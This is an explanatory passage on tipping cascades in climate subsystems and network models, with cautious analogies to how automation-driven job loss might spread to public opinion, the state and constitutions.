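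The mechanism is more credible than the dates. In this model, the circulation collapses when Greenland's meltwater reaches 35,000 cubic metres per second, but other studies usually put the lower limit at about 100,000. The experiments also leave out the circulation's effect on the ice, which would probably slow Greenland's melting and speed up West Antarctica's. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* describes the uncertainty about Antarctic meltwater's effect on the circulation as considerable. Even if the protection is real, it would come with up to 4.3 metres of sea-level rise from West Antarctica.

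The result doesn't fit easily with any model that gives each link a fixed sign. In *A place for stabilization alongside tipping cascades* (2026), Sinet reports that the latest assessment of 20 links between climate subsystems classed 15 as destabilising, four as stabilising and one as unclear. Sinet argues that a single sign can hide competing influences whose balance depends on circumstances, as in the link from West Antarctica to the circulation.

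### Opinion, labour markets and constitutions

Applying these results to society is an inference, because the models contain no measured response times for public opinion, labour markets or constitutions. One could assume that public opinion can shift within months, labour markets within years and constitutions within decades.

Labour's influence on opinion would then be accelerating. Opinion could turn against elected government and settle there while jobs were still disappearing. If the upheaval itself turned opinion, polls from before the layoffs would give no useful warning, and labour statistics would be a better place to look for one.

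Labour's influence on the constitution would be decelerating. A constitution might outlast several years of mass unemployment if workers then regained their leverage. If the loss were permanent and large enough, the constitution's slow response would only delay the change. If courts and elections still worked ten years after workers lost their leverage, that would therefore be weak evidence that the loss was harmless. Restoring that leverage within those ten years, however, might still protect political rights.

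Public opinion could remove some of this protection by turning a brief push into a lasting one. Three years of layoffs may be too short to tip a constitution directly but long enough to tip opinion. If opinion shows hysteresis, it stays hostile to elected government after employment recovers and can keep weakening the constitution for decades.

Slower automation would help if the danger comes from the number of people who lose their jobs each year, because spreading the losses over 20 years instead of five lowers that number. But if the danger comes from a half-finished transition, in which many people have lost their old work and there is no settled way of supporting them, slower automation would prolong it.

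The assumed speeds may also be wrong, since a coup can end a constitution in a day. Public opinion may not have a threshold. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) compare eleven kinds of transition in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* and find that abruptness, irreversibility and early warning do not always carry over from one field to another. In one of their examples, a bundle of nearly identical fibres can fail suddenly under a growing load, but if the fibres vary widely in strength, damage accumulates gradually and no single threshold appears. If citizens differ just as widely in how much hardship would turn them against their government, opinion would shift gradually as jobs disappeared, without tipping at any one moment.

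## How network structure affects the size of a cascade

A cascade between two subsystems either reaches the second or stops. In a network of hundreds, one subsystem that tips may affect no others, a small group or almost the whole network, depending largely on how the links are arranged. Researchers have mostly studied this in networks of a hundred or more subsystems, or "nodes". Not every result holds for a network of only three, such as a society divided into the economy, the state and culture.

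### Watts's threshold model

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) asked why a few small shocks grow into enormous cascades when many similar ones die out. He replaced the differential equation with a rule that a node tips permanently once the tipped share of its neighbours reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 0.18, a node with five neighbours tips as soon as one of them does, because one fifth is 0.20, but a node with six neighbours needs two tipped neighbours, because one sixth is only about 0.17.

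Watts calls a node vulnerable if one tipped neighbour is enough to tip it, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k for a node with k neighbours. When a single tipped node starts a cascade in a large random network with few links, no other node has more than one tipped neighbour at first, so only vulnerable nodes can pass the cascade on. The cascade can spread widely only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that makes up a large share of the network.

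Watts derived the condition for such a cluster:

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbours, ρₖ is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z is the mean number of neighbours. A link from a tipped node leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k pₖ/z, because well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links. That node is vulnerable with probability ρₖ, in which case it tips and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. Summing k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ/z over all k therefore gives the average number of further links that each link activates. A cascade grows if this number exceeds 1, just as an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

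For a network in which any two nodes are equally likely to be linked and every threshold is 0.18, the condition gives these values:

| Mean number of neighbours, z | Further links activated per link |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Wide cascades are possible only when z, the average number of neighbours per node, is between about 1.02 and 5.76. In sparser networks, almost every node is vulnerable, but the network is broken into small pieces. In denser networks, most nodes have so many neighbours that one tipped neighbour makes little difference.

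Near the sparse limit, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected nodes are much more likely than others to start a large one. Near the dense limit, almost every shock dies out at once, but a rare one tips nearly the whole network. Once the vulnerable cluster has tipped, the remaining nodes each have several tipped neighbours, so they tip too. In one series of 1,000 trials at z = 6.14, Watts saw only one cascade, which tipped the whole network, and the network would have seemed very stable to anyone who saw only the other 999 trials.

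That network was outside the theoretical range for cascades, which assumes infinitely many nodes. In *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, Whitney found how cascades can spread outside this range in finite networks. Two tipped vulnerable nodes can together tip a shared neighbour that needs two tipped neighbours, and this neighbour then spreads the cascade to another group of vulnerable nodes. In a network of 10,000 nodes, tipping two vulnerable nodes was enough to start a total cascade, although no vulnerable cluster had more than 21 nodes. Whitney also found that networks with the same average number of neighbours per node (z) differed greatly in how often they contained such shared neighbours, so we probably can't tell from averages which networks are at risk.

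Variation among nodes has mixed effects. Watts found that varied thresholds allow large cascades under a wider range of conditions, because some well-connected nodes then have low thresholds. In the bundle of fibres described earlier, however, varied strengths prevented sudden failure. Knowing that citizens tolerate different amounts of hardship is therefore not enough to tell whether opinion will shift gradually. Variation in the number of neighbours makes a network less vulnerable to random shocks.

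### Clusters, two-way links and the Amazon

Dense networks are safe in Watts's model because a node responds to the share of its neighbours that have tipped, so each extra neighbour dilutes the influence of the others. In the model of Krönke and colleagues, influences add up instead. Each node follows the equation for a single subsystem, plus a term d·x for every node that links to it, where d is the link strength and x is the linking node's state, which is close to 0 before tipping and close to 1 afterwards. As with the offset link, an untipped neighbour contributes almost nothing, so an extra link can only push a node towards tipping. In this model, cascades start at lower link strengths as the number of links per node rises.

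The rule that suits political rights depends on what supports them. If a government needs the cooperation of unions, courts, churches and the press but can manage without any single one, the share rule fits better, and having a wide range of supports protects those rights. If instead each lost support gives the government a separate reason to curtail rights, the losses add up.

Krönke and colleagues tipped one randomly chosen node in each network, applied no forcing to the others, and counted how many of them tipped as a result. A single link needs a strength of about 0.183 to tip the node it points to. (This corresponds to an offset link of about 0.37 in the earlier equations, where states run from −1 to 1.) In random networks of 100 nodes, cascades began at lower link strengths and usually tipped either almost none of the nodes or almost all of them.

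Krönke and colleagues varied two features of the networks to find out why. Making more of the links two-way lowered the critical strength only slightly. Increasing the clustering, which is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, clearly lowered it. They attribute the effect of clustering mainly to the feed-forward loop, in which X influences Z both directly and through Y. Y can add to the pressure on Z without tipping itself, as in the hopping described earlier.

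Wunderling, Stumpf and colleagues (2020), in *How motifs condition critical thresholds for tipping cascades in complex networks*, measured the effect of each pattern separately. A feed-forward loop lowers the critical strength from 0.183 to 0.162, but a two-way link lowers it only to 0.180. At a strength of 0.162, Y has moved about a seventh of the way towards its tipped state, which is enough, together with the direct link, to tip the target. If a random network grows while the number of links per node stays the same, feed-forward loops become rarer and the critical strength approaches that of a single link. The arrangement of links also matters little in dense networks. Krönke and colleagues found only small differences between types of network once nodes had about 19 links on average.

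The most realistic network Krönke and colleagues studied came from the Amazon rainforest. Trees draw up groundwater and release it into the air, and it falls as rain on other parts of the forest. A patch that has turned into savannah passes on less water. They took simulated moisture flows for 2014 and kept only the largest, so that each patch had five links on average. Cascades began at a link strength of about 0.08, less than half the strength needed with a single link. Some cascades tipped only one of two tightly connected regions, one in the north and the other in the south-west. Wunderling and colleagues found feed-forward loops and similar patterns about ten times as often in the Amazon network as in a random one.

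The result concerns the layout of the network. Krönke and colleagues gave every link the same strength, regardless of the volume of water, and drew no conclusions about the forest itself. *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) describes a simulation that used the actual volumes and produced cascades in several parts of the basin. The simulation still assumed that a tipped patch passes on no moisture, which overstates the effect, since savannah also releases some.

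### Influences that depend on two subsystems at once

The three-way links described earlier give two subsystems a joint influence on a third, proportional to the product of their states. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* reports that in the same model, on random networks with an average of four links per node, a cascade needed a pairwise strength of about 0.12 without joint influence, and less as the joint influence grew stronger.

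Joint influence alone does little to trigger tipping, because it depends on the product of two subsystems' states, which is close to zero as long as either state is. In a group of three fully linked subsystems, one of which had already tipped, the other two stayed where they were until the joint strength reached about 1. Joint influence mainly amplifies the effect of pairwise links. These links first shift the two remaining subsystems slightly, and the tipped one then multiplies the effect of each shift on the other. A joint strength of 0.2 lowered the pairwise strength needed to tip all three from about 0.15 to below 0.1.

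A negative joint influence has the opposite effect. At −0.5, the three subsystems needed a pairwise strength of about 0.2. A social counterpart might be a public that would tolerate either the loss of labour's leverage or a captive press alone, but becomes alarmed and organises when it sees both. The study also ran the model on one Facebook user's network of friends, where a joint strength of −0.05 stopped a cascade that would otherwise have occurred. Only the pattern of friendships came from data. The thresholds and strengths were assumptions, so the test is not evidence that opinions spread this way.

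### Networks that depend on each other

Every node in these models has a built-in threshold. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) showed that interdependence can make two networks collapse abruptly, even if each would fail gradually alone.

One example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each node needs a particular partner in the other network, and it works only while it belongs to its own network's largest connected cluster. If some power stations fail, others lose their connection to the main grid and stop working. The communication nodes partnered with all these stations then fail and cut off other communication nodes, which causes more power stations to fail.

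The difference from a single network is visible in two short equations for random networks. S is the share of nodes in the working cluster, and z is again the mean number of neighbours:

Single network: S = 1 − e^(−zS)

Two interdependent networks: S = (1 − e^(−zS))²

The square appears because a node must be connected to the cluster in both networks. As z falls, S in a single network shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at z = 1. In the interdependent pair, S is still 0.51 at z = 2.4554, then drops abruptly to zero as z falls further. When nodes have four neighbours on average, a single network keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, while the pair collapses after losing 39%.

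Interdependence also removes an advantage of hubs, the few nodes with many links. In a single network, hubs keep the network connected when failures are random, although Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) note in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* that attacking the hubs quickly breaks it apart. In the interdependent model, a hub fails whenever its partner does, and that partner may have very few links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that a more uneven distribution of links therefore makes the pair of networks more fragile.

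Later work showed that the collapse is not always abrupt. *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (Son, Grassberger and Paczuski, 2011) confirmed the abrupt collapse for random networks, but found that two interdependent lattices, in which nodes link only to nearby nodes, collapse gradually, and even less sharply than a single lattice. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) found that random networks also collapse gradually if few enough nodes depend on the other network. When every node in B depends on A and the two networks have the same number of links, this happens if fewer than about 21% of the nodes in A depend on B.

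*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports an abrupt collapse however small the share of dependent nodes, which seems to contradict the result for lattices. The results probably differ because of the distance between partners, the nodes that depend on each other. In Son and colleagues' lattices, partners occupy the same position, so damage in one lattice hits the same neighbourhood in the other. Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, summarise models in which this distance varies. When partners are close together, the collapse is gradual. At intermediate distances, a local hole opens and spreads, and the networks are most fragile. When partners are far apart, failures occur throughout the system and the collapse is abrupt.

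*Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory test of this mechanism. The experiment used two thin superconducting films separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. Alone, each film lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed and regained it along the same path as it cooled. When strong currents flowed through both films, a spot that had stopped superconducting heated the spot opposite, and the two films switched abruptly and with hysteresis. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in a physical system, but not that it exists in institutions. In simulations of the same kind of material, Yadid and colleagues found that long-range coupling can protect the superconducting state, because heat that spreads further is weaker at each point.

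Links can also absorb a shock. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled power grids in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours. When the share of nodes linked to a second grid rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, a grid's chance of a large cascade fell by about 70%, because the second grid took up some of the load. Adding more links raised the chance again by letting in more load from the other grid, and made the largest cascades across both grids bigger. Loans between banks pose a similar trade-off. A welfare state could likewise absorb some of the shock when workers lose their jobs, if it had enough revenue of its own.

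### Three domains and six links

The economy, the state and culture can affect one another through six directed links. If each link is either present or absent, there are 64 possible patterns, and if each can be destabilising, stabilising or absent, there are 729. Researchers can examine each pattern individually, so they do not need averages.

The average number of links per domain would be a misleading guide to the size of a cascade. Suppose that in one country the economy influences the state and culture, while in another the state and culture influence the economy. Both countries have two links and therefore the same average, but a loss of labour's leverage, which begins in the economy, can spread to other domains only in the first. Averaging over random starting points, as Krönke and colleagues did, is no better a guide, because in the gradual disempowerment scenario the first shift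 is expected in the economy.

Watts's condition for wide cascades does not apply either, because it assumes that the cascade starts from a tiny part of the network, and with three domains the first to tip is already a third of the system. According to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, large cascades occur at any threshold if enough nodes have tipped at the start.

His rule for a single node still works. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* gives a version for directed links, in which a node responds to the share of tipped nodes among those that influence it. Suppose the state and culture both have a threshold of 0.6:

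- If only the economy influences the state, the state tips when the economy does, because all of its influences have tipped.
- If culture also influences the state, the economy alone is just half of the total, and the state holds.
- If the economy influences culture as well, culture tips first, and the state then follows because both of its influences have tipped.

The second link protects the state, but the third makes it vulnerable again, so the number of links alone is a poor measure of the danger. In the last case, as in Whitney's finite networks, a stable node tips because two of its neighbours have tipped.

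For the model in which influences add up, the published results include several patterns small enough to apply to three domains. X is the subsystem that tips first, and the others have no forcing of their own:

| Pattern of links | Critical link strength |
|---|---|
| X to Z only | 0.183 |
| X and Z in both directions | 0.180 |
| X to Z directly and through Y | 0.162 |
| All six links | about 0.15 |
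| All six links, joint influence of 0.2 | below 0.1 |
| All six links, joint influence of −0.5 | about 0.2 |

If X is labour's leverage, Y culture and Z the state, the route through culture lowers the link strength needed by about 11%. Having all six links lowers it by about 18%. Both reductions are small compared with the uncertainty about the link strengths, which nobody has measured. Joint influences and the forcing already acting on each domain could matter more. The table covers only destabilising pairwise links of equal strength, and a stabilising link could block a route.

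The work on interdependent networks applies less directly, because its abrupt collapses arise among the many nodes inside each network. A domain does have such an interior, made up of firms, agencies or citizens, but no one has mapped which of them depend on which. One idea does carry over to three domains, namely that links can create a threshold where none existed before. Suppose a domain has no self-reinforcing feedback, so that its state follows

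dx/dt = −x³ − cx + a

with c greater than zero. It then has only one resting state at any forcing a, and it changes smoothly as a rises. Now link two such domains in both directions with strength σ, under the same forcing. As long as they move in step, each obeys

dx/dt = −x³ + (σ − c)x + a

If the link strength σ exceeds c, the pair has two stable states, a threshold and hysteresis. With three domains and all six links, the linear term becomes (2σ − c)x, so links half as strong are enough to produce the same behavior. If c is 0.3, σ must exceed 0.3 with two domains but only 0.15 with three. Abrupt change is therefore possible even if surveys show that public opinion responds gradually to job losses, provided that opinion, the state and the economy also reinforce one another strongly enough.

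## Simulated domino effects in the climate

Little is known about how strongly the climate's large subsystems affect one another, so researchers who simulate cascades among ice sheets, ocean currents and forests have relied heavily on a survey of experts. Nobody has measured the equivalent links among the economy, the state and culture.

### Probability factors

For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues surveyed 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006 about five events: loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions, in which the tropical Pacific stays unusually warm. Of the 52 experts, 43 gave probabilities.

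The experts first estimated how likely each event was under a given amount of warming. They then imagined learning that another of the events had already been triggered, and stated how much this would change their estimate. The ratio between the two estimates is the probability factor:

probability factor = probability of B if A has already been triggered ÷ probability of B

A factor above 1 indicates a destabilising link, and a factor below 1 a stabilising one. For Greenland's effect on the Atlantic circulation, the range was 1 to 10, so an expert who had given the circulation a 4% chance of collapse might raise that to as much as 40%. For the circulation's effect on Greenland, the range was 0.1 to 1, because a collapsed circulation brings less heat north. For West Antarctica's effect on the circulation, it was 0.3 to 3, so the link could be stabilising or destabilising. Most respondents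 expected some effect in 12 of the 20 possible pairings of a first and second event, and in seven of those 12 they expected the second event to become more likely.

These ranges are based on experts' beliefs and depend on how Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers. They merged the answers of all experts who agreed with the majority on the direction of an effect, so the upper end is the highest value that any of these experts gave, and the dissenters' answers are missing. They also asked for a single range at all levels of warming, although an event's probability cannot increase by a factor of 10 if it already exceeds 10%. The weight given to each expert also makes a large difference. For warming of 2 to 4 °C above the level of 2000, the lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events was 36% if all experts counted equally, but 16% if their weights could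 vary widely. The upper bound was close to 100% in both cases.

One could similarly ask political scientists how much more likely they would consider the end of free elections if they learned that workers had lost their leverage. Their answers would have a weaker basis, since the climate experts could at least draw on simulations of how meltwater affects an ocean current.

### Four subsystems and 3.7 million runs

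Wunderling and colleagues turned the probability factors into link strengths for a model of four subsystems: the two ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. They left El Niño out of the main analysis because its response to warming is especially uncertain. Each subsystem follows the standard equation, with warming as the forcing and an offset link from every subsystem that affects it:

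τ dx/dt = −x³ + x + 0.385 × T/T* + d × Σ s(x′ + 1)/10

T is the warming since pre-industrial times, and T* is the subsystem's own threshold in degrees, so the forcing reaches 0.385 when T reaches T*. The constant τ sets how slowly the subsystem responds. The last term is a sum over all the driving subsystems, where x′ is the state of each one and s is the strength of its link. The overall strength d scales every link. At d = 0 the subsystems are isolated, and at d = 1 the links matter about as much as each subsystem's own dynamics.

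| Link | Range of s | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland to Atlantic circulation | 1 to 10 | Meltwater |
| Atlantic circulation to Greenland | −10 to −1 | Less heat carried north |
| Greenland to West Antarctica | 1 to 10 | Higher sea level |
| West Antarctica to Greenland | 1 to 2 | Higher sea level |
| Atlantic circulation to West Antarctica | 1 to 1.5 | Heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
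| West Antarctica to Atlantic circulation | Up to 3, either sign | Competing effects of meltwater |
| Atlantic circulation to Amazon | Up to 4, either sign | Shifted rainfall |

Each of the two links with an unclear sign can be destabilising, stabilising or absent, which makes nine coupling structures. Wunderling and colleagues varied warming from 0 to 8 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, and d from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. For each combination of warming and d, they ran 100 random sets of thresholds and link strengths through all nine structures, about 3.7 million runs in total. Each run continued until the subsystems settled.

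They counted a cascade whenever two or more subsystems tipped at one level of warming but not at 0.1 °C less. This definition does not show that one subsystem tipped another, because a small step in warming can carry two unlinked subsystems over their thresholds together. Such coincidences probably account for only a small part of the results. For example, if the thresholds of two unlinked ice sheets are spread evenly between 1 and 3 °C, both tip in the same step in about 5% of runs.

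### Tipping up to 2 °C of warming

Tipping occurred in 61% of the runs with warming of up to 2 °C. One subsystem tipped alone in 22%, two tipped together in 21%, three in 15% and all four in 3%. Most cascades occurred between 1 and 3 °C. They were rarer at higher temperatures because most subsystems had already tipped.

Greenland initiated up to 65% of the cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the Atlantic circulation 13%. The circulation took part in about as many cascades as either ice sheet but started fewer, so it mainly transmitted them. Both ice sheets affect it, and it affects them and the Amazon. The Amazon could only come last because, in the model, it affects no other subsystem. When Wunderling and colleagues added El Niño as a fifth subsystem, Greenland's share fell to 40%, but the ice sheets remained the main initiators.

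These roles partly reflect the definition of the initiator as the subsystem whose own threshold is closest to the warming at which the cascade occurred. Subsystems with low thresholds, such as Greenland, are bound to be counted as initiators often. Bdolach and colleagues, who use the same definition, point out that an initiator in this sense need not tip.

At full link strength, the average threshold was about 1.2 °C lower for West Antarctica, 2.75 °C lower for the Atlantic circulation and 0.5 °C lower for the Amazon. The first two thresholds fell to about 2 °C, the middle of the 0.8 to 3.2 °C range that earlier research gives for Greenland. Most of the drop occurred by d = 0.2. In the model's equation, with s = 10 and d = 0.2, the loss of Greenland's ice adds about 0.4 to the pressure on the circulation, which is enough to tip it without any warming. At that link strength and above, the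 circulation tips when Greenland does, so a stronger link can hardly make it tip sooner.

### What stronger links change

Stronger links made cascades larger but hardly changed how often anything tipped. An offset link has almost no effect until the subsystem driving it starts to change, so warming usually has to tip the first subsystem. For example, if Greenland's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.2 °C of warming, it is below 2 °C in half of the runs, however strong the links are.

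Bdolach and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer threshold estimates and two more subsystems, the low-lying basins of East Antarctica and the sinking of surface water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas. They reported the results up to 2 °C for different maximum values of d:

| Maximum d | Any tipping | One subsystem | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 75% | 9% | 1% |
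| 0.25 | 89% | 62% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 47% | 11% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 31% | 7% | 57% |

Without links between subsystems, the threshold ranges would still produce some tipping in about 86% of runs. Most of the rise from the earlier model's 61% is therefore due to the new thresholds and the additional subsystems. Strong links add roughly another ten percentage points, because subsystems that have begun to shift push one another before any of them has tipped. The first cascades in this network occur at about 0.5 °C of warming, although the lowest threshold of any isolated subsystem is 0.8 °C.

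By contrast, the share of runs in which three or more subsystems tip together rises from 1% to 57%. If society works in a similar way, whether workers lose their leverage would depend mainly on AI and the labour market. The strength of the link from labour to politics would have little effect on that, but a large effect on how much else changes if they do lose it.

### Why the shares are not forecasts

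The 61% figure describes a set of model runs. It would be the probability of tipping at 2 °C only if those runs represented the real uncertainty, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

The most important assumption is that every value within a range is equally likely. No evidence shows that d is as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1, yet about four fifths of the runs use a d above 0.2, where the strongest links can tip a subsystem on their own. If weak links are more plausible, large cascades should be far less common than in the simulations. Wunderling and colleagues also drew all thresholds and strengths independently. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since the circulation's effects on Greenland and on West Antarctica, for example, are probably correlated.

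Converting expert answers into link strengths is another weak point. A probability factor of 10 becomes s = 10, although the factor multiplies a probability and s adds to a pressure. For example, a factor of 1 meant that an expert expected no effect, but s = 1 at full overall strength adds about half of the pressure needed to tip a subsystem.

The runs also hold the temperature constant for tens of thousands of years, so they show what a given level of warming would eventually cause if it never declined. According to Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of ‘cascading’ tipping points in a warming world* (2025), an article by researchers who work with the model, some tipping occurs in about 15% of runs if warming peaks at 2 °C and then settles at 1 °C, and in 66% if it peaks at 3 °C and settles at 1.5 °C.

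Wunderling and colleagues describe their model as a source of hypotheses for more detailed models to test, and say it is not meant to make predictions. Later work often uses the word "risk" for similar model results. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, for instance, defines tipping risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one of the same four subsystems tips.

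### The loop between Greenland and the Atlantic

Using a simpler model in which each subsystem is either on or off, Gaucherel and Moron had suggested that the loop between Greenland and the Atlantic circulation might stabilise the whole climate. In the simulations of Wunderling and colleagues, the loop mainly protected Greenland, whose average threshold tended to rise while those of the other three subsystems fell.

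If Greenland's own threshold is 1.5 °C, s is −5.5 (the middle of its range) and d is 0.2, the equation implies that a collapsed circulation reduces the pressure on the ice sheet by about 0.22. This raises Greenland's threshold to roughly 2.4 °C, but the same collapse makes West Antarctica more likely to tip. Carbon Brief reports that leaving out the links between Greenland and the circulation can change the expected number of tipped subsystems by more than a factor of two.

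The 2024 review *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* summarises what researchers had learned about such links since the expert survey. By Carbon Brief's count, it covers 19 links, of which 13 are destabilising, two are stabilising and four have competing or unclear effects. The later assessment that Sinet cites has two more stabilising links. The review rates both links in the Greenland–Atlantic loop as strong and the evidence for them as robust. But in climate models that include an ice sheet, Greenland's melting has so far had only a moderate effect on the circulation. These models may underestimate the effect, because most models are too coarse to represent the ocean eddies, about 10 kilometres wide, that carry meltwater away from the coast.

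The evidence for other links is weaker. In the 2021 simulations, the effect of Greenland's ice loss on West Antarctica had the same range as the meltwater link, up to 10, but the review rates it as only moderate. Higher seas can start or speed up the retreat of ice that rests on ground below sea level, as most of West Antarctica's does. Kriegler and colleagues had already noted that a finding published after their survey might require reassessing this link. If the link is weaker than in the simulations, they overstate how often the two ice sheets tip together.

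The review concludes that cascades cannot be ruled out at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming over centuries to millennia, or over shorter periods above 2 °C. This claim is much weaker than a percentage estimate, but it better matches the evidence on individual links.

### Simulations that start from emissions

In *Tipping interactions and cascades on multimillennial time scales*, Couplet and Crucifix used emissions as the input instead of constant temperatures. They used SURFER, a simple model of the climate and the carbon cycle that already included the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. They split the Antarctic ice into three parts and added the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon, for a total of six subsystems that can tip. In their 100 scenarios, humanity emits between 50 and 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon after 2024. Temperatures rise, peak and slowly fall as the ocean and rocks absorb carbon dioxide.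 They ran every scenario to the year 100,000 with 1,000 different sets of thresholds, response times and link strengths.

They also set the strength of the meltwater link more directly, using the amount of meltwater that would tip the circulation by itself instead of converting a probability factor. They took a range of 100,000 to 500,000 cubic metres per second for this critical flow from earlier simulations. The link's strength is one divided by the critical flow. The method works for any link whose driver has a measurable output, but for most of the others they still had to translate the review's ratings, such as "weak" or "strong", into numbers.

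Of the 4,114 tipping events in these simulations, 78% involved a single subsystem and 22% were cascades. The share of parameter sets that produced each kind of event depended heavily on emissions:

| Event | Up to 300 billion tonnes of carbon | Up to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Any tipping | 6.7% | 69.9% |
| Cascade of two subsystems | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| Cascade of three subsystems | 0.2% | 4.2% |

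The lower limit is compatible with the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2 °C, and the upper limit corresponds to current policies, with warming of up to 2.7 °C in 2100. The 6.7% figure is far below the 61% in the earlier simulations, mainly because ice sheets respond so slowly that they can survive temporary excess warming.

The simulations contained no cascade in which Greenland's loss tipped the Atlantic circulation, although this is the textbook example of a climate cascade and was common in the results of Wunderling and colleagues. One reason is that in Couplet and Crucifix's model, Greenland's effect on the circulation depends on how fast the ice melts rather than how much has melted. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. If all of it melted within 1,000 years, the average flow would be about 80,000 cubic metres per second, which is less than the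 lowest flow they assumed could tip the circulation alone. An ice sheet that only just crosses its threshold melts even more slowly. If the circulation does collapse, it does so much faster than the ice sheet and can cool Greenland soon enough to prevent the ice sheet's loss, so Greenland no longer counts as part of the cascade.

This rescue explains why 23.8% of the cascades were stabilising, meaning that at least one subsystem survived because of the change. In one example, raising emissions from 2,100 to 2,150 billion tonnes tipped the Atlantic circulation and the East Antarctic basins but saved the Greenland ice sheet, which had been lost in the lower scenario.

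Couplet and Crucifix also used a stricter test for initiators. They reran the higher-emission scenario for one subsystem while keeping all the others as they behaved in the lower-emission scenario. If the subsystem still tipped, the extra emissions alone were enough to tip it, and it counted as a potential initiator. By this test, the Atlantic circulation was a potential initiator in about half of all cascades and Greenland in about 18%, nearly the reverse of the earlier ranking. A cascade can have several potential initiators or none, so the test cannot always identify a single cause.

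Couplet and Crucifix's strongest evidence that the links matter comes from running the same scenarios with all links switched off, a comparison that real events usually don't allow. Links raised the share of runs in which West Antarctica, the East Antarctic basins and the Atlantic circulation tipped, most clearly at emissions of 2,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes. With or without links, few subsystems tipped at lower emissions and most tipped at much higher emissions. Links lowered the share for Greenland. They made little difference for the Amazon on average, because the Atlantic circulation could push it either towards or away from tipping. Couplet and Crucifix call their results "illustrative rather than predictive", but the comparison does show that, within the model, links cause some subsystems to tip that otherwise would not.

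### Feedback through a shared temperature

Subsystems can also affect one another by changing the global temperature. Bare ground absorbs more sunlight than ice, and a dying forest releases carbon. Warming is still a common driver, but the subsystems also alter it, so each can influence all the others without a direct link.

Bdolach and colleagues added this feedback to their six-subsystem model. They assumed that losing Greenland's ice would warm the planet by 0.13 °C, losing the ice of West Antarctica or the East Antarctic basins by 0.05 °C each, and dieback of the Amazon by 0.2 °C. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation, or of sinking in the Labrador and Irminger Seas, would cool it by 0.5 °C. The share of runs with any tipping up to 2 °C stayed at 95%, as expected, since a subsystem in the model changes the temperature only after it has tipped. The share in which five or six subsystems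 tipped together fell from 10% to 7%, because the cooling from a collapsed current kept some of the others from tipping. But when links were weak, the feedback made cascades slightly more common, because the first subsystems to tip were usually the ice sheets, whose loss adds warming.

The feedback also allowed the Amazon to start cascades, which it could not do otherwise, and it initiated about 5% of them. A map of direct links can therefore miss an initiator that acts only through the common driver. National income might be a similar driver in society. If automation ended labour's leverage but made a country much richer, the extra income could relieve pressure on its politics even though the direct link was destabilising. If the gains went abroad and public revenue fell, the indirect effect would add to the pressure.

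In the simulations of Couplet and Crucifix, feedback through temperature always made tipping more likely, by up to 10 percentage points for a given subsystem and scenario. It had a smaller effect than the direct links. The difference from Bdolach and colleagues' result comes largely from how the two studies treat the Atlantic circulation. Couplet and Crucifix set the circulation's effect on global temperature to zero because their model cannot represent the temperature response, which may switch between cooling and slight warming over the centuries after a collapse.

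## Calculating cascade probabilities from link strengths

Wunderling and colleagues turned the experts' probability factors into pressures on each subsystem's state. Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026), in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, object that such a factor applies to a probability, not to a state such as the volume of an ice sheet. They therefore drop the state variable and calculate only with probabilities. (Wunderling is an author of both models.)

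*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) had already used an expert survey to set the likelihoods of five tipping points and their interactions in a probabilistic economic model. With realistic assumptions about how policymakers treat uncertainty, the estimated social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $15 to $116. The newer framework is simple enough to work through by hand, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

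### The formula

Each subsystem is either intact or degraded. In one time step, an intact subsystem collapses with probability c and a degraded one recovers with probability r. In the long run, an isolated subsystem is degraded for a share D of the time:

D = c / (c + r)

At this value, collapses and recoveries balance. A link changes the collapse probability of the subsystem it points to. Bara and colleagues give each link a weight w and replace c with

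c′ = c × (1 + Σ w⁺D) / (1 + Σ w⁻D)

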